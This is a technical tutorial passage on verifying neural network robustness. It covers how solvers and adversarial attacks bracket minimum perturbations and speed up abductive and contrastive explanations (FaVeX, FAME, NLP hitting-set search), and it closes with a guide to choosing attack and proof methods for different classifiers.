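An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but a solver may return fractions. Suppose the two inputs of the one-ReLU network are pixels with values 51 and 77. The network outputs class 1 if the inputs, scaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1.5, or 382.5 on the pixel scale. The nearest real-valued solution raises both pixels by 127.25, to 178.25 and 204.25. Rounding gives 178 and 204, which add up to 382, so the network outputs class 0 again. Raising the first pixel to 179 restores class 1 and makes the largest change to a pixel 128.

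Declaring the pixels as whole-number variables avoids the problem but gives the solver more variables to branch on. A proof that no adversarial example exists doesn't need this change, because if no real-valued input within ε has another class, no image file within ε does either.

Each feature also needs a lower and an upper limit, or the solver may return an impossible value, such as a negative salary. Ignatiev and colleagues also applied this check to the rival methods, counting a point only if running the model confirmed it and its values lay within the permitted ranges. However, they treated every column as numerical, so their network encoding allows a column that records yes or no as 1 or 0 to take the value 0.6.

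Unordered categories are usually encoded with one feature per category, and the solver needs a constraint that exactly one of these features equals 1. Verifiers that work with intervals have a related limitation because, as *FAME* explains, an interval from 1 to 4 can't exclude 2 and 3. A proof over the whole interval still holds for the permitted values, but an adversarial example may use a value that isn't permitted.

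Every query should also include the constraints between features, because they can change the explanation. For example, a weekend visit to an empty restaurant with a price of $ and a wait of 0–10 minutes has class "yes" under the five rules from 2019. Lengthening the wait to over an hour changes the class, so {wait} is a contrastive explanation. But an empty restaurant is unlikely to have such a long wait. If we rule out that combination, the number of patrons has to change as well, and the explanation becomes {wait, patrons}. The loop for contrastive explanations works as before, as long as the instance satisfies the constraints.

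### What each outcome proves

The table assumes that the deployed model has confirmed every adversarial example and that the solver answers correctly when it finishes.

| Method | Adversarial example found | None found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing all counterexamples to a class | the nearest one on the complete list gives the minimum distance | every input has the same class | the examples found so far are real, but a nearer one may exist |
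| One contrastive explanation | no smaller subset of the changed features is enough, but other changes may be fewer or smaller | none exists within the limit, or anywhere if there is no limit | the latest witness is real but may change superfluous features; without a witness, nothing |
| Gradient attack | its distance is an upper bound on the minimum | nothing | any example found so far is real; otherwise nothing |
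| Search attack | its distance is an upper bound on the minimum | nothing, unless the attack tried every allowed input | any example found so far is real; otherwise nothing |

Running the model on a claimed adversarial example immediately shows whether it is real. An incorrect proof that none exists can go unnoticed, for example when a mistake in the constraints excludes valid inputs. Running an attack within the same limit is a useful check that takes little compute. If the attack succeeds, the constraints or the solver must contain an error.

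### Bracketing the smallest perturbation

A confirmed adversarial example at distance U shows that the minimum distance is at most U. A proof that none exists within L shows that the minimum is greater than L. An attack and a solver can therefore narrow the range from both sides:

1. Run an attack and set U to the distance of its best adversarial example. Set L to 0.
2. Choose a limit between L and U, and ask the solver whether an adversarial example exists within it.
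3. If none exists, raise L to that limit. If the solver returns one, lower U to its distance.
4. If the solver runs out of time, leave both unchanged and try a limit closer to L, where the smaller region makes a proof easier.
5. Stop when the range is narrow enough.

In the one-ReLU network with the instance (0.2, 0.3), suppose an attack has found an adversarial example at distance 0.6.

| Limit | Solver's answer | Range for the minimum |
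|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.45 | none | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| 0.525 | an example at 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| 0.48 | none | 0.48 to 0.51 |

After four queries, we know that the attack's perturbation was between 18 and 25 per cent larger than necessary. The true minimum is 0.5, so the actual excess was 20 per cent. Carlini and colleagues used much the same method in 2017 to narrow the range to 0.001.

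Modern verifiers use the same idea within a single query, but they bracket the current class's smallest lead over the other classes instead of the distance. In the verifier that *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes, linear bounds on the network give a lower limit on this lead, and inputs from gradient attacks give an upper limit. The verifier keeps splitting the problem until both limits are positive or both are negative.

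The earlier example network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and its output must be at least 1.5 for the class to change. Interval arithmetic allows an output of 2, so the current class could trail by 0.5. An attack can reach an output of at most 1, which leaves the current class ahead by 0.5. One split raises the lower limit on the current class's lead from −0.5 to 0.5, which matches the attack's result.

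### Starting from an attack's result

Attacks can also save work in the algorithms that compute explanations. These algorithms repeatedly check whether freeing certain features can change the class. If it can, an attack can often find such a change quickly, so a proof is required only when no change is possible. The explanation keeps its guarantee because each class change is confirmed by running the model and each proof comes from the solver.

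A simple way to combine the methods is to start the loop for contrastive explanations from an attack's adversarial example. The loop then needs no solver call to fix the features that the attack left unchanged. If an attack has changed 20 pixels of a 1,024-pixel image, the loop needs at most 20 calls instead of 1,025, and its result never changes more pixels than the attack did.

In an earlier example, another class needed 6 points, and a greedy attack changed features a, b and c although b and c were enough. Starting from {a, b, c}, the loop can fix a because changing b and c together still adds 6 points. It can't fix b or c because changing the other alone adds only 2 points. The loop therefore reduces the attack's result to {b, c} in three calls.

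### Class changes on a large network

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (December 2025, presented at the ECOOP conference in 2026) describes FaVeX, an algorithm that computes distance-restricted abductive explanations and runs attacks throughout the computation. It is meant for networks so large that most of the solver's queries time out.

The usual loop keeps a feature fixed after a timeout, which makes class changes harder to find later, because fewer features can vary. FaVeX divides the features into three groups instead:

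| Group | Result when the feature varies together with all free features | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | the solver proves that the class can't change | the feature stays free |
| Decisive (called a counterfactual in the paper) | the solver or an attack finds a class change | FaVeX fixes the feature |
| Unknown | neither within the time limit | the feature stays free |

The search leaves the unknown features free, so its region keeps growing and a class change becomes easier to find. The explanation consists of the decisive and unknown features. Fixing all of them guarantees the class, because the solver has proved that varying the invariant features alone can't change it.

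The paper's example is a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The usual loop finds that features 1 to 5 and 8 are invariant and that feature 6 can change the class. Its queries for features 7 and 9 time out. With the new definition, feature 7 stays free after its timeout, and the verifier then finds class changes for features 8 and 9. The explanation grows from three features to four, but only feature 7 remains unresolved.

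The effect was much larger on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs. Each query had a 60-second limit, and the table gives averages over only three images per dataset.

| Images | Definition | Pixels in the explanation | Decisive pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | usual | 452 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Handwritten digits | three groups | 457 | 207 | 74 minutes |
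| CIFAR-10 photographs | usual | 731 | 0 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | three groups | 733 | 467 | 1.8 hours |

When the usual loop failed to find a class change, that didn't mean the network was robust. On the digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.25, but the network was trained for robustness only up to 0.2. Adversarial examples existed, and the loop missed them because it fixed so many pixels after timeouts.

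The class change for each of the 207 decisive pixels may also alter the invariant and unknown pixels, up to about 577 pixels in all, so these are not 207 one-pixel attacks. Each change is a real adversarial example within the distance limit, but reducing it to a contrastive explanation would take more queries. Someone who needs only one adversarial example can run an ordinary gradient attack with every pixel free to change.

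### The attack on newly freed features

FaVeX first runs 10 steps of PGD from one random starting point, varying all the free features. If this fails, it runs a narrower attack that exploits the similarity between successive queries. This attack takes the input where the previous search came closest to a class change, keeps its values for the features that were already free, and varies only the newly freed one. It runs 128 searches in parallel, starting from both ends of the new feature's range and from random values in between.

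The classifier with the score 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ shows why this works. Let the instance be (1, 1, 1) and the limit 0.45, and suppose the algorithm frees x₂ first. The attack raises x₂ to 1.45, which lowers the score from 2 to 1.55 and leaves the class unchanged. The algorithm then frees x₁. With x₂ still at 1.45, lowering x₁ to 0.55 gives a score of −0.25 and changes the class. If x₂ had returned to 1, the same change to x₁ would have given a score of 0.2 and left the class unchanged.

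*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* also measures what each part of the algorithm contributes. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds one part to the row above. Binary search tries to free batches of features at once. Reusing branches means starting each query from the ReLU splits of the previous one. FaVeX itself stops trying batches after the first failure on a single feature. The small network is a traffic-sign classifier with 100 ReLUs, and its explanations use the usual definition. Explanations for the large network, which has about 230,000 ReLUs, use the three groups.

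| Version | Small network, time | Digits, large network: time | Decisive pixels | Photographs, large network: time | Decisive pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 s | 7,980 s | 142 | 6,869 s | 464 |
| Binary search | 477 s | 9,165 s | 148 | 8,284 s | 464 |
| + reused branches | 275 s | 9,116 s | 151 | 8,231 s | 467 |
| + narrower attack | 55 s | 5,407 s | 196 | 8,305 s | 468 |
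| + return to single features (FaVeX) | 30 s | 4,447 s | 207 | 6,533 s | 467 |

The narrower attack made the computation five times as fast on the small network. On the digits, it found 45 more decisive pixels and cut the time by about 40 per cent, but it made almost no difference on the photographs. Most of the improvement over the usual definition came from leaving the unknown pixels free, since even the simplest version with three groups, which frees one feature at a time, found 142 decisive pixels on the digits. All the versions also use ordinary gradient attacks.

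### How far an explanation is from minimal

FAME uses attacks after it has computed an explanation, to estimate how many superfluous features remain. To compute the explanation, it first finds linear bounds on how much each feature can help another class. Suppose the bounds show that another class trails by at least 10 points and that three features can contribute at most 2, 3 and 7 points. Freeing the first two is safe because they contribute at most 5 points together, but freeing all three might not be, since the total could reach 12. FAME therefore frees the first two as a batch and keeps the third in the explanation, then computes tighter bounds and tries again.

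Because the bounds are cautious, some features in the explanation may be unnecessary. FAME tests each feature by letting it vary along with those already freed and running an attack (the fast gradient sign method in the experiments). If the class changes, the feature has to stay. These tests can run in parallel. Freeing more features later can only make a class change easier, so a necessary feature stays necessary. This is not true of features that seem safe to free, because two features that are each harmless to free alone may change the class when freed together.

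A feature remains undecided if the attack fails for it, so the explanation can shrink by at most the number of undecided features. An exact solver then tries to remove these features from the explanation. The table gives averages per image.

| Network | Features in FAME's explanation | Undecided after the attack | Removed by the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 225.1 | 44.2 | 0.7 |
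| Digits, convolutional | 122.1 | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 332.7 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 322.4 | 219.6 | 0.0 |

The explanations were much closer to minimal than the attack results indicated. On the convolutional network for traffic signs, the attack left about 220 features undecided, but the solver removed none of them. If the solver settled all its queries, each of those features had a class change that the attack missed. A stronger attack, such as PGD with restarts, would probably give a tighter limit on how many features could be removed.

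On a residual network for CIFAR-10, the exact method consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME still produced explanations, but nobody knows how far they are from minimal.

### Sparse attacks on text

Earlier work on text used attacks to speed up a search for explanations. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* uses the hitting-set search to explain predictions such as whether a film review is positive. The explanation must contain at least one word from every set of words that can be changed to alter the prediction.

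An attack that changes ten words of a review shows only that the explanation must contain at least one of them, while an attack that changes a single word shows that the explanation must contain that word. Because a verifier may return an input with many changed words, the method adds batches of attacks that change only a few. It picks k words at random, applies the fast gradient sign method to them and keeps the changes that alter the prediction. After each success, it lowers k and tries again. This reduces the number of slow verifier queries.

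The attacks operate on the vectors that represent words. The method typically lets each vector vary within the smallest box that contains the vectors of the nearest words, for example the closest 15 or 25. Most points in the box don't correspond to any word, so an attack may change the prediction without producing a real text. The guarantee still covers every replacement by one of those nearest words, but the explanation may contain more words than it would need if only real words were allowed as replacements. To get an adversarial text, one would have to choose actual words and run the model again.

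### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the type and size of the model, the distance, and whether a proof is necessary:

1. Choose a distance that reflects what an attacker can change, and set the ranges and constraints for the features.
2. For a linear classifier with two classes or a single decision tree, compute the nearest adversarial example exactly. This takes polynomial time.
3. For other models, run an attack from the table below and confirm the result on the deployed model. If the attack fails, add restarts or try one that doesn't use gradients.
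4. If any adversarial example will do, stop at the first confirmed one. If it should change few features, shrink it with the loop for contrastive explanations.
5. If the task requires the minimum distance or a proof that no adversarial example exists, use the exact method in the last column. Use the attack's distance as the upper bound.
6. If the solver runs out of time, report the range between the two bounds.

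| Model | Distance | First attempt | Exact method for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | L0 | greedy attack of Kantchelian and colleagues | MaxSAT, MILP or constraint programming |
| Tree ensemble | L1, L2, L-infinity | LT-Attack | MILP or constraint programming |
| ReLU network with tens of ReLUs, tabular data | L0 | loop for contrastive explanations | MILP |
| ReLU network with tens of ReLUs, tabular data | L1, L2, L-infinity | minimum-distance attack | MILP |
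| Image network with up to a few thousand ReLUs | L-infinity | PGD with restarts | MILP with a distance limit |
| Image network with up to a few thousand ReLUs | L0 | GRS | FocusBranch, for up to about five pixels |
| Larger image network | L-infinity | PGD with restarts | branch and bound with a small distance limit |
| Larger image network | L0 | GRS | FocusBranch, for up to about three pixels |
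| Any model that reveals only its predicted class | any | boundary search, such as HopSkipJump | none, because a solver needs the model's structure |

The size limits for networks are approximate, because solving time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number of ReLUs. A network trained for robustness may be easier to verify than a much smaller one with ordinary training. Timing the solver on about ten inputs at the intended distance limit is worthwhile before attempting proofs for a whole test set.
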